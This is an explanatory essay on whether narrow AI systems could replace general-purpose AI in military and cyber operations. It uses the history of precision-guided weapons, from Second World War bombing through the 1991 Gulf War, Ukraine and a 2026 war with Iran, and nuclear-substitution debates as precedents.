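# Whether narrow AI can substitute for general AI in military and cyber operations

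## What do "narrow", "general" and "substitute" mean?

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI), also called specialised AI, is software built for, or restricted to, a limited set of tasks that its makers choose in advance. A general-purpose model is trained for broad use rather than for one task, and users can apply it to many tasks, including some that nobody foresaw. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Armed forces can use both kinds of AI in combat and in cyber operations (attacking and defending computer networks). Some strategists and some AI safety advocates believe that specialised systems can supply most of the advantage expected from general ones, so a state could forgo general systems and remain secure.

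The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a "last mile module" that guides a drone onto its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the many military systems called AI, quotes the maker's claim that the module also copes with moving targets. It has no other use. An officer can ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to translate an intercepted message, draft a supply plan or look for a flaw in a piece of software, though no small drone could carry the computers that a frontier model runs on. The claim in dispute is that a state with enough devices like the module, each bought for its own purpose, would have little need of the language model. Whether that is true depends partly on facts about weapons and software, and partly on what one counts as narrow and as replacing something.

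### The range of tasks

The usual measure of generality is the range of tasks a system can take on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, calls systems "general-purpose" if they can perform a variety of tasks and have no single function or domain. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) calls a system general if outside users can ask it to do a large number of tasks.

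Both definitions depend on counting tasks, and there is no agreed way to do that. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next word", and how general the system looks depends on the description. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, is a similar borderline case. The *International AI Safety Report* counts it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many problems, but someone who thinks of molecular structure as one domain would call it narrow. Recognising tanks could likewise count as one task, or as perhaps a dozen if conditions such as snow, smoke and camouflage nets are counted separately.

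Since the count is imprecise, a graded scale seems more useful than two categories. An influential scheme by Morris and colleagues had only two, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and propose levels instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, records their objection. At level 1, a system masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the ability even to a closely related task. Level 2 covers a family of related tasks, such as board games. Level 3 covers domains that call on different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. Level 4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains, and level 5 covers all of them. The top of this scale is close to what most people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive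 tasks at least as well as people.

People often judge how general a system is by other properties, three of which are misleading. One is size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They would also class a language model as specialised if it offers outsiders only next-word prediction. This is a flaw in their measure, because a user can get an answer to almost any question through next-word prediction.

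Skill is also separate from generality. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at level 1 of generality because it does nothing else. General systems, in turn, are not skilled at every task. The *International AI Safety Report*, using evidence from before December 2025, describes general-purpose systems that answered expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image.

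In military writing, generality is most easily confused with autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, although they act on their own in traffic. Wood and colleagues report that the German firm Helsing has tested software called Centaur, which took full control of a Saab Gripen fighter in air combat against a piloted one, with a human aboard to supervise. Centaur is highly autonomous but does only one kind of task. A chat model that waits for each question has little autonomy but can handle a very wide range of tasks.

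### Four systems on the scale

The Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile from the South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace, is at the narrow end. Its seeker, the part that finds and follows the target, uses an image-recognition program that was trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images and can lock on to fixed targets without the operator in an emergency. Wood and colleagues calculate that that many frames would make 3.7 to 9.25 hours of video, and they doubt that this is enough for a weapon that kills people. However reliable the program is, it is at level 1 because its makers would have to collect new images and retrain it to give it a different job.

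A specialised general model is harder to classify. It is a general-purpose model given further training in one field, such as malicious code or intelligence reports; some authors call it a vertical model. It looks narrow, and its seller may call it narrow. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that it still counts as general-purpose because of how developers make the two kinds of system. They train a task-specific system on examples of a task paired with correct answers, which it learns to reproduce. They train a general-purpose language model to fill in words hidden from arbitrary text, and to do this well it has to form an internal representation of language. The model can then use that representation for many jobs it wasn't trained to do. Further training adjusts the representation without removing it.

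The third case is a general model confined by its scaffold, the software around a model that chooses its inputs, gives it tools and checks its outputs. An air force might place a general model inside a program that feeds it only maintenance logs and accepts only a part number in reply. This system is specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' measure, since its users can ask for only one thing, but by Wang and colleagues' measure it is a general-purpose model with a restrictive scaffold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the profile of the same underlying model may vary hugely with its tools and surroundings. Somebody had to build the general model first, and the owner can remove the scaffold without retraining anything. A state that relies on such systems therefore still relies on general AI, however narrow each system looks to its operator.

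An unconfined frontier model that has tools and can communicate freely with its user is at least at level 3. Arguments over AGI are roughly about whether such a model has reached level 4.

Regulators have met the same difficulty. The European Union's AI Act, in the wording that Wang and colleagues quote, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can do many different jobs well, regardless of how it is brought to market. A New York bill does not clearly separate narrow from general AI. It defines AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which suits task-specific software, but its provisions on the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) plainly concern generative models.

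Wang and colleagues find four differences between general-purpose and task-specific models that matter to a regulator: general-purpose models have so many uses that they are a poor target for rules, they are hard to evaluate, they raise new legal concerns, and many separate parties share in building and deploying them. The difficulty of evaluation bears most directly on the choice between narrow and general systems. To test a task-specific system, an evaluator holds back some of the data with known answers and compares the system's output with them. The task is clear, the range of inputs is limited, and a second evaluator can repeat the result. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, so evaluators fall back on tests of broad abilities such as reasoning, which are often only loosely linked to performance at a particular real job. This favours narrow systems for military buyers,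 who want an error rate before they field a weapon, but only while conditions in the field resemble those in the test. Wang and colleagues would base rules on a model's use and its effects rather than on the model itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the AI Act ended up stricter towards some specialised systems than towards general ones, as if a general practitioner had more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist.

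### Are today's foundation models narrow?

Several authors class foundation models as narrow AI, even though "foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) classed every AI system then in existence as narrow and reported that experts generally agreed general AI was many decades away.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) now take the opposite view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They argue that current large language models are already AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account of the comment for the University of California, they take general intelligence to mean abilities across many domains, with real strength within them. It cannot require perfection or mastery of everything, because no individual human would qualify. They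 rank the evidence in three tiers, from adequate conversation through expert problem-solving to revolutionary discovery, and find that frontier models meet the first two.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on tests is poor evidence of flexibility in unfamiliar conditions, which was the original meaning of the term. They argue that the models have made gains in "narrow competence" while people still frame the tasks, judge the results and correct the mistakes. Their workplace evidence comes from studies dated 2023 to 2025, which is old for this technology, but their conceptual point does not depend on those studies.

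*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independently published monograph, reaches a similar conclusion by redefining "narrow". It calls a system narrow if a human has to adapt it whenever circumstances change. By this definition foundation models are "(mostly) narrow", because people write the prompts, choose the documents and do the further training. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) goes further and argues that humans are not general. It holds that people are good at the tasks they evolved to do and poor at much else. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, loses to programs that are not hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle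 learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time or memory, so the principle has little bearing on real minds.

These authors disagree less about what the models can do than about what to measure. The range of tasks is the right measure for substitution, because a state wants to know whether it can hand over a new task without building a new system. Kriuk's definition doesn't easily capture this. It classes both the Cheongeom's targeting program and a frontier model as narrow, although retyping an instruction for the model is far less work than collecting several hundred thousand images for the program. (Kriuk does allow that narrowness comes in degrees.) The definition is still a useful reminder that directing a general model takes human work, and that a comparison which leaves out this work makes the model look better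 than it is.

### What a substitute would have to replace

In economics, a substitute does another input's work, and a complement makes the other input more valuable. The same machine can be both. Several countries are developing uncrewed combat aircraft to fly as wingmen under a human pilot's command. Such an aircraft substitutes for a second piloted fighter and complements the lead pilot, whose judgement now directs several aircraft. Software can also be both. The American company Palantir describes its product MetaConstellation as combining computer-vision models that detect and track vehicles with an interface that takes questions in plain language. Better detection gives users more to ask about, so the narrow vision models make the more general interface more valuable. In such a case, evidence that the narrow part works well does not show that its owner could drop the general part.

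The meaning of "substitute" also depends on what is being replaced. The smallest case is a single task, such as keeping a drone on its target for the last few hundred metres. A fair trial of two systems on the same targets can settle whether one can replace the other at that task.

A job is more than a list of tasks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialisation, cite a long line of research finding that people's work always goes beyond what their instructions prescribe. An intelligence analyst may read images, translate and write summaries, and a specialised tool may exist for each task. Someone still has to notice when a translation contradicts an image and decide which to believe. Morris and colleagues count such abilities, including learning new skills, as part of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* gives the example of knowing when to ask a human for clarification.

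The largest unit is a state's overall military position: whether it can deter or defeat its rivals. This depends on many jobs, including some that nobody has yet thought of, and on what the rivals have. A state could use specialised systems to match a rival in ninety jobs out of a hundred and still lose because of the other ten, or those ten might not decide wars. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialisation in services that a system offers to outsiders, but they grant that an entity which wants autonomy and resilience for itself may have good reason to seek generality. They add that, for a country, keeping the whole chain of production in its own hands could be a matter of national security.

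Advocates of specialised AI tend to offer evidence about particular tasks, but the claim that a state could do without general AI is about the state's overall position. Successful trials of a missile seeker would not prove that claim, nor would a single failure of the seeker disprove it.

### The weak link

Some arithmetic shows how success at tasks can fail to add up to success at a job. Suppose that a job has ten steps and that all ten must go right. A specialised system does nine of them correctly 99% of the time, but the tenth lies outside its field and it manages that one only half the time. A general model is right 95% of the time on every step. The figures are invented. If the steps fail independently of one another, the probability of finishing the job is the product of the probabilities of the steps:

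- specialist: 0.99⁹ × 0.50 ≈ 0.46
- generalist: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The specialist is better than the generalist at nine of the ten steps, but it finishes the job 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the generalist. To match the generalist, it would need to succeed at the tenth step about 66% of the time. Improving at the other nine steps would not help much, because even if it never failed at them, it would finish the job only 50% of the time.

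Real steps rarely fail independently. A misread map at the start may spoil every step after it. This changes the size of the gap but cannot put the specialist ahead. A job never succeeds more often than its weakest step, so the specialist cannot exceed 50%. The generalist fails each of its ten steps 5% of the time, so even if no two failures ever fall on the same attempt, it still succeeds 50% of the time.

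The assumption that nobody gets a second try matters more. If someone can detect a failure at the tenth step and repeat the step once with the same odds, the specialist's success rate rises to 75% on that step and 69% on the whole job. With the same second try, the generalist's rate on the whole job reaches 63%. Fields differ greatly in whether they allow another try. For example, a program that searches software for flaws can try again thousands of times, while a missile can't be fired again after it hits the wrong vehicle.

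A human can also take the tenth step. If the human gets it right 95% of the time, the specialist and the human together finish the job 87% of the time, far more often than the generalist alone. This is the best argument in the example for specialised systems, and it describes how armed forces already use many of them. But a general model that is right 95% of the time on the tenth step could achieve the same 87%. The specialist and the generalist are substitutes on any one step, but they are complements over the whole job because each raises the value of the other. Perfecting the nine specialised steps adds about four percentage points to the job's success rate when the tenth step succeeds half the time, and about eight when it succeeds 95% of the time.

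The human's 95% success rate can also vary. The human has to be reachable, and Ukrainian firms build last-mile modules because jamming so often cuts off contact with the pilot. Wood and colleagues expect the demands on a commander to grow as the machines under command become more numerous and sophisticated, and they expect pressure to reduce the human's role as combat speeds up. In the example, if haste or overload pushes the human's success rate on the tenth step below about 66%, the generalist working alone does better.

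## How far did precision weapons replace massed bombing?

Precision-guided munitions are bombs, shells and missiles that correct their course towards a target after release. They are the usual precedent for the claim that specialised systems can substitute for something much larger. A guidance kit does only one job, yet a few guided bombs can destroy a bridge that would once have taken a fleet of bombers. The precedent is narrower than people often suppose. Guidance greatly reduced the number of weapons needed to hit a fixed target at a known position, but armed forces still need very large numbers of weapons. By August 2026 the United States had reportedly fired nearly all of its stock of two types of guided missile.

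### Trading accuracy for numbers

The usual measure of a weapon's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. Suppose that the misses follow a bell curve centred on the aim point, with the same spread σ in every direction. The chance that a weapon lands farther than a distance R from the aim point is then exp(−R²/2σ²). By definition this chance is one half when R equals the CEP, so σ drops out and the chance becomes 0.5^((R/CEP)²). If a weapon destroys anything within a lethal radius R, the chance that a single shot succeeds is

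P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

The chance that n independent shots all miss is 0.5^(n(R/CEP)²). An attacker who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit has to bring this down to 0.1, which takes

n ≈ 3.32 × (CEP/R)²

shots (3.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 10). With a lethal radius of 10 m, the numbers come out as follows:

| CEP | Chance that one shot hits | Shots for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
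| 1,000 m | 0.007% | about 33,000 |
| 100 m | 0.7% | about 332 |
| 10 m | 50% | 3 or 4 |

Because the formula squares the ratio, a tenfold gain in accuracy has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in the number of weapons. A larger explosion also increases the ratio by raising R, so accuracy could also replace nuclear yield.

The formula assumes that the attacker aims at the right place, the weapon works and reaches the target, one hit is enough, and the shots are independent. Most disappointments with precision weapons happen because one of these assumptions is false.

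### From the Second World War to the Gulf

American planners made a similar calculation in 1942. *AWPD 42 Tab C*, part of the US air war plan, analyzes the 8th Bomber Command's raids on German-occupied Europe, in which average errors ranged from 390 to 2,890 feet. The planners expected the error to be about 1,000 feet (300 m) in the long run, one and a half times the error in target practice, and used that figure to work out how many bombs each target would need.

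Crews did worse than this in 1943. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the average error that year was 1,200 feet, and only 16% of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. These two figures don't fit the formula. With a CEP of 1,200 feet, 38% of bombs should have landed within 1,000 feet, while a 16% share implies a CEP of about 2,000 feet. The misses probably didn't follow a bell curve, since some crews bombed the wrong place. The 1942 planners had already allowed for "obviously wild shots". At a CEP of 2,000 feet, a 90% chance of landing one bomb within 10 m of a target takes more than 12,000 bombs.

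The Allies made up for poor accuracy with volume. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) reports that the Allies dropped 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European theatre, half of it on Germany, and 656,400 tons in the Pacific.

The evidence for Vietnam is weaker. A former Secretary of the Air Force claimed in 1991 that a target the size of an aircraft shelter could take 9,000 bombs in the Second World War, 300 in Vietnam, and now a single laser-guided bomb from an F-117 stealth aircraft. The claim appears in *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the Gulf War air campaign by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO took it from a collection of quotations supplied by Lockheed, the maker of the F-117, so it is closer to advertising than to a survey.

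The numbers are at least consistent with the formula. With a lethal radius of 10 m and a 90% chance of a hit, 9,000 bombs correspond to a CEP of about 520 m, 300 bombs to 95 m and one bomb to 5.5 m. The wartime CEP of 520 m (1,700 feet) lies between the two readings of the 1943 data. GAO disputed the one-bomb figure.

### The 1997 review of the Gulf air campaign

The United States and its allies bombed Iraqi forces and facilities for 43 days in early 1991. Television showed guided bombs flying down ventilator shafts, and Texas Instruments advertised its most advanced laser-guidance kit, Paveway III, with the slogan "one target, one bomb".

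To test such claims, GAO combined wartime records of which aircraft and weapons were used against each of 862 strategic targets with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage assessments, which covered only 357 of those targets. GAO counted an attack as fully successful if the last assessment found that it had met its objective and that the target needed no further strike. GAO also interviewed more than 100 pilots.

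To test the slogan itself, they examined 20 targets with a single aim point each, such as bunkers, bridges and radar sites, that aircraft had attacked with Paveway III bombs. Each target had received at least two bombs, with an average of four and a maximum of ten. This was partly because a direct hit often failed to destroy a hardened target, as the Department of Defense pointed out in reply. Commanders also often didn't know whether an earlier bomb had worked. At Tallil airfield, at least seven laser-guided bombs hit one bunker, although video from the aircraft showed that the third and fourth had already done the required damage.

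The F-117 also did less well than its supporters claimed. The official hit rate was 80%, but about a third of the reported hits lacked supporting video or conflicted with other records, and GAO put the true rate between 55% and 80%. Crews released a bomb on only 75% of planned strikes, mostly for reasons that circular error probable (CEP) doesn't measure, so a planned strike had a 41% to 60% chance of hitting its target. GAO's review still called this highly effective.

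Massed bombing continued during the campaign, and 92% of the munitions that US forces used were unguided. Targets that were successfully destroyed received an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions, while those not successfully destroyed received about 9 tons of guided and 54 tons of unguided munitions. B-52s alone dropped 72,000 bombs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the United States dropped 85% of the daily bomb tonnage that it had averaged against Germany and Japan in World War II.

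The closest available evidence to a direct comparison comes from 13 bridges that the US Navy attacked, where analysts could tell which weapon had done the damage. Crews used 34 laser-guided bombs to bring down three spans, or about 11 bombs per span, and 85 unguided bombs to bring down one. By the formula, this ratio corresponds to less than a threefold gain in accuracy, though it rests on only one span destroyed by unguided bombs. The guided bombs cost $420,000 per span and the unguided bombs $120,000. A laser-guided bomb cost more than $30,000 on average and an unguided one $649. These figures leave out the cost of flying, and GAO noted that unguided bombing can require more flights and so expose more aircraft to enemy fire.

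An earlier summary of the findings angered the Air Force's supporters. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that it had left the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons performed no better than older and cheaper systems. The complaint has some merit. Pilots preferred guided bombs for bunkers, aircraft shelters and armoured vehicles, and unguided ones for depots and troops in the field, so an average over all targets compares weapons used for different jobs. For most targets, the records also did not show which weapon had done the damage.

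GAO accepted that small targets took clearly fewer laser-guided bombs than unguided ones, in this war and earlier ones. Some pilots called it "ridiculous" to expect an unguided bomb to hit a tank consistently from high altitude. But the data refute the claim of "one target, one bomb". GAO also judged that, if the unguided tonnage contributed to the campaign's results, a campaign with only small numbers of guided weapons would have struggled to achieve the same results.

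### Seeing and finding the target

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that somebody has to keep on the target. Cloud, smoke, dust and high humidity can block the laser or hide the target from the crew. The cloud ceiling over Baghdad is at or below 3,000 feet only 9% of the time, compared with 33% at Osan in South Korea and 64% at St Petersburg. A weapon that worked well over Iraq in 1991 could therefore have been useless on many days in a European war.

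Guidance also can't correct a mistake about where the target is. Suppose reconnaissance has placed a missile launcher somewhere within a circle of 300 m radius, and each weapon destroys everything within 10 m. To be sure of destroying the launcher, the attacker has to cover the whole circle. That takes at least (300/10)² = 900 weapons, however accurate they are, and nearer 1,100 in practice because the areas they destroy must overlap to leave no gaps. If the attacker instead fires repeatedly at a single estimated position that is 300 m off, a weapon with a CEP of 10 m will miss every time, and a much less accurate one would have a better chance.

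Moving targets create this problem quickly. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a study by the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, reports that the fastest Russian targeting cycles take three minutes and others take 30. A shell takes 75 seconds to fly 25 km. A truck moving at 20 km/h covers 300 m in 54 seconds, so it can leave the circle while the shell is in the air. The Russian cycle works best when gunners locate the target in at least two ways, for example with drones and with radar that tracks incoming shells.

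Poor intelligence limited the 1991 campaign in this way. Planners identified less than 15% of Iraq's nuclear-related facilities before the bombing ended, and the hunt for mobile Scud missile launchers produced no confirmed kills. More accurate bombs would have changed neither result. An air force that cuts its bombs' median miss distance from 100 m to 10 m gains little until its reconnaissance improves to match.

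### Jamming in Ukraine

Satellite guidance solved the weather problem because a bomb or shell steered by GPS does not need a clear view of its target. In 1997 GAO reported that some experts worried GPS guidance would make weapons vulnerable to jamming. The Gulf War had not been a test of this because Iraq made almost no use of electronic countermeasures.

The war in Ukraine tested Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from at least four satellites. These signals are faint when they arrive, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. It can also send imitation signals with false times, which make the shell miscalculate its position and steer off course.

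In April 2023 a Kyiv Post analysis credited the Excalibur shell with landing within 4 m of its target at ranges of up to 50 km. The same outlet later reported much worse results in combat. Researchers had collected data on nearly 3,000 shells that Ukrainian crews fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The share that hit fell from 55% in January to 6% in August, although the data for the later months were incomplete. Confidential Ukrainian assessments, quoted in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, also put the hit rate below 10% before Ukraine's forces abandoned the shell, and concluded that the existing versions had "lost" their potential.

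For a 90% chance of at least one hit, a gun crew needs three shells when the hit rate is 55% and 38 when it is 6%. By the formula above, the hit rate would fall that far if the CEP grew about 3.6 times. The crew probably needed even more shells than this, because false signals push successive shells in the same direction, so extra shots help less than the calculation suggests.

Jamming is not a permanent answer to guided weapons. A US official told reporters that the Pentagon had expected Russia to defeat some of them and had worked with Ukraine on remedies, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian electronic warfare jams some US weapons in Ukraine* (2024). RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* describes one such remedy for the JDAM, a kit that turns a plain bomb into a GPS-guided one. The receiver detects the direction of the jamming and ignores signals from that side, but keeps using satellites elsewhere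 in the sky. The defender can respond by placing several jammers around the target. Jammed JDAMs still fly and explode, but they lose the accuracy they were bought for. The number of unguided bombs that one guided weapon can replace therefore changes from month to month and depends partly on what the opponent does.

### Why numbers came back

The nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells in the Ukrainian data amount to about 11 a day, while both armies have fired thousands of ordinary shells a day for much of the war. Ordinary shells cost far less, need no satellite signal, and suit targets such as trench lines, which have no single point to hit.

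Cheap drones changed the choice between numbers and accuracy by offering both. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) calls this "precise mass", meaning accurate, comparatively cheap uncrewed systems that armed forces can use in large numbers. It reports that Ukraine could make four million drones a year and was losing about 10,000 a month. For comparison, the United States built around 300,000 military aircraft during all of the Second World War. Precise mass became possible only after technologies such as precision guidance, commercial satellites and, for some drones, AI had spread.

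Attackers send the drones in large numbers partly because defenders can still shoot down an accurate weapon. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that Russia can afford to use the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies into its target and explodes, even if only 10% or 20% get through. If every Shahed that gets through hits its target, Russia would have to send 22 drones at the lower rate, or 11 at the higher, for a 90% chance of at least one hit. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, 22 drones cost $1.1 million, while a single American air-launched cruise missile can cost up to $2 million. If the defender shoots down 20 of the drones with million-dollar missiles, it spends $20 million.

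This arithmetic again treats the shots as independent, but interceptions often aren't. RUSI's *Iskander* reports that Ukraine intercepted only 20 of the 128 ballistic missiles of two types that Russia launched between the start of 2025 and the summer. In many attacks, however, the defenders stopped either all of the missiles or none. If interceptions were independent at that rate, at least one of two missiles would get through about 98% of the time. If the defence instead stopped every missile in 16% of attacks and none in the rest, at least one would get through in 84% of attacks, however many Russia sent. An attacker in that position gains more from learning what makes the defence fail than from adding missiles.

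Horowitz and Schwartz expect cheap drones to complement expensive weapons rather than make them obsolete. The drones can overwhelm air defences, while submarines and stealth aircraft, which are hard for an enemy to find, can strike the main target. American doctrine defines mass as a concentration of combat effects at the decisive place and time, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. Four accurate bombs on one bunker count as mass by that definition, so precision reduced the number of bombs needed but did not replace mass itself.

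### The war with Iran and the limits of stockpiles

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how quickly a modern force can use up guided weapons. NDTV's *36 Hours, 3,000 Guided Munitions* cites a *Foreign Policy* estimate that the attackers and their allies used more than 3,000 guided munitions and interceptors in the first 36 hours, or about 2,000 a day. US forces' share included about 250 JDAMs and 120 Tomahawk cruise missiles. In the whole 1991 Gulf War, US forces used about 17,000 guided bombs and missiles, or 400 a day. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 figure includes Israeli weapons and defensive interceptors, but the increase is still large.

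By August, the US Army had fired almost all of its two types of long-range ground-launched missile, and the military had used a little less than half of its Tomahawks, according to Reuters reporting in i24NEWS's *US has used "virtually all" long-range precision missiles in the Iran war*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated that fewer than 827 of about 2,200 Patriot interceptors remained, and fewer than 278 of 452 longer-range THAAD interceptors. Commanders reportedly began to let Iranian missiles and drones land if they were heading for empty parts of US bases. The Jerusalem Post's *Low stockpiles of US long-range precision missile raise concerns* reports that the shortage might also force the United States to rely more on piloted bombing missions, which put crews at risk, in a new round of large-scale attacks.

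In September the Pentagon's inspector general confirmed that the Iran war had caused a munitions shortfall, after the Pentagon's spokesman said in August that the military had everything it needed. Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026) gives the inspector general's estimate that munitions accounted for $22.3 billion of the $33.4 billion the war had cost by the end of June. The inspector general's report also describes "strategic inventory gaps" and production bottlenecks, according to Ynet's *US acknowledges for first time that war in Iran caused weapons shortage* (2026).

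This shortage was partly a choice. The think tank blames decades of small inventories, an arms industry organised for peacetime, and a budget process in which munitions usually lose out to ships and aircraft. A government could change these policies, but it could not end the shortage quickly. NDTV notes that factories need specialised tools and trained workers, and that guidance kits contain rare-earth components from an industry that China dominates.

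Cost still tends to keep stocks of precision weapons small, as GAO warned in 1997. The more a weapon costs, the fewer a state can buy and the more reluctant commanders are to use it. In 1991, commanders stopped firing Tomahawks after two weeks, either because of the expense or because officials in Washington disliked the television pictures of daylight strikes on Baghdad. The formula gives the number of weapons per target, so a tenfold reduction in that number saves nothing if there are ten times as many targets.

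### When precision did replace mass

Precision weapons replaced massed bombing most fully in attacks on single fixed structures, such as bunkers, bridges and aircraft shelters. An army spread over a square kilometre of open ground has no single point to aim at, so a larger warhead helps more than better guidance. Covering that area with lethal circles of 10 m radius takes at least 3,180 weapons, however accurate they are, and about 3,850 if the circles overlap enough to leave no gaps.

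Even for a single structure, the attacker has to know its position to within roughly the weapon's lethal radius and be able to tell afterwards whether the weapon destroyed it. The guidance has to work despite weather and jamming, and the weapon has to get past the defences. The attacker also needs a large enough stockpile to cover every target, since each one still takes a few weapons.

An opponent can interfere with nearly all of this. Iraq hardly interfered in 1991, when its air force mostly fled or hid and the coalition could return to any target it had missed. In Ukraine, Russia interfered with the guidance of Excalibur artillery shells within months, and Iran fired enough missiles and drones to run down its opponents' interceptors. The strongest evidence that precision weapons can replace massed bombing therefore comes from the 1991 war, which was fought against an unusually passive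 enemy.

Much of the guided bomb's effectiveness also depended on support aircraft and analysts. Aircraft in the 1991 campaign flew about 40,000 sorties against ground targets and 50,000 in support, including refuelling, jamming and fighter cover. A laser-guided bomb could replace other bombs meant for the same point, but not the tanker, the jamming aircraft or the analyst who chose the target. Their work became more valuable when a few bombs were enough to make use of it.

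## Have states given up weapons because a substitute existed?

Advocates of specialised AI expect states to give up a whole class of powerful system because something narrower can do its work. States have considered similar exchanges for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. No state has given up its nuclear arsenal because precise conventional weapons could replace it. The United States gave up biological weapons while it had nuclear ones to deter a germ attack, which is the closest of the three cases to a successful substitution. It also planned to replace its older cluster munitions, but too few replacements were ready in time, so it kept the old ones.

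### How accuracy replaces nuclear yield

Blast weakens with distance. The distance R at which an explosion can still crush a given target grows only with the cube root of its yield Y:

R ∝ Y^(1/3)

Doubling the distance therefore takes eight times the yield. The chance that one weapon destroys a point target depends on the ratio of R to the CEP, as it does for ordinary bombs. A weapon with half the CEP needs only half the lethal radius, and so an eighth of the yield, to have the same chance. In other words, halving the CEP is worth about as much as an eightfold rise in yield. Starting from a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 400 m, the equivalents are:

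| CEP | Yield (TNT equivalent) for the same chance |
|---|---|
| 400 m | 1 megaton |
| 200 m | 125 kilotons |
| 100 m | about 16 kilotons |
| 4 m | 1 ton |

A hundredfold gain in accuracy thus cuts the required yield from a megaton to a ton, which some conventional bombs can carry. Younger (2000) notes in *Nuclear Weapons in the Twenty-First Century* that a very accurate long-range missile might not need an explosive, because its warhead arrives at thousands of metres per second. At 3 km per second, each kilogram of warhead carries roughly the energy of a kilogram of TNT.

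The cube-root rule is only approximate. The pressure from a small explosion doesn't last as long, so a sturdy structure may survive a peak pressure that would crush it in a large explosion. The weapon also has to get within a few metres of the target, and enough rock or concrete can prevent that.

### Soviet and American claims

In the 1980s, some people in both superpowers thought conventional weapons could take over nuclear tasks. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov headed the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. *Marshal Ogarkov and The New Revolution in Soviet Military Affairs* (FitzGerald, 1987) found that he and other leading officers equated the new conventional weapons with nuclear ones in their tasks, ranges and targets. *Non-Nuclear Deterrence in U.S. Strategic Policy* (Valenzuela, 1992), a thesis by an American naval officer, makes a similar case for the United States. It quotes a Soviet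 work on tactics that required a "high-accuracy" weapon to have at least a 60% chance of destroying its target on the first shot. Three shots at 60% would give a 94% chance.

Better weapons were only part of the reason for the Soviet shift toward conventional weapons. FitzGerald (1986) writes in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* that Soviet leaders had concluded by 1977 that neither side could shield itself from nuclear retaliation. Ogarkov wrote that only suicides would gamble on a nuclear first strike. Soviet planners therefore wanted to be able to win a European war without nuclear weapons, but they kept their strategic nuclear forces to deter the other side from using its own.

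### Paul Nitze's argument

Paul Nitze was an unlikely advocate of nuclear disarmament. He had led the drafting of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that called for an American military build-up against the Soviet Union, and he later negotiated arms treaties for President Reagan. He set out his case for conventional deterrence in The Washington Post (1994). It has four premises:

1. The main threats to the United States now come from regional aggressors such as Iraq, North Korea or Libya.
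2. Nuclear weapons do not deter these governments, because they do not expect the United States to use them.
3. Precise conventional weapons can carry out many of the missions once reserved for nuclear weapons.
4. The United States can and will use conventional weapons, so an aggressor has to take the threat seriously.

Nitze concluded that the main American deterrent should rest at least partly on conventional weapons.

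Nitze's evidence for the second premise was that Iraq had started a nuclear programme and fired missiles at Israel despite facing far stronger nuclear powers. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait while a huge conventional force gathered against it, so its behaviour in 1990 is no better evidence for conventional deterrence. Nitze partly conceded this when he wrote that perhaps no strategic weapon can deter a tyrant. A reply published by the Naval Submarine League suggests that a clear warning of the consequences may have stopped Saddam Hussein from using his chemical weapons in the war. The reply came from American submariners, whose service operated much of the nuclear force, but what stopped him is a fair question, and the Gulf War does not settle it.

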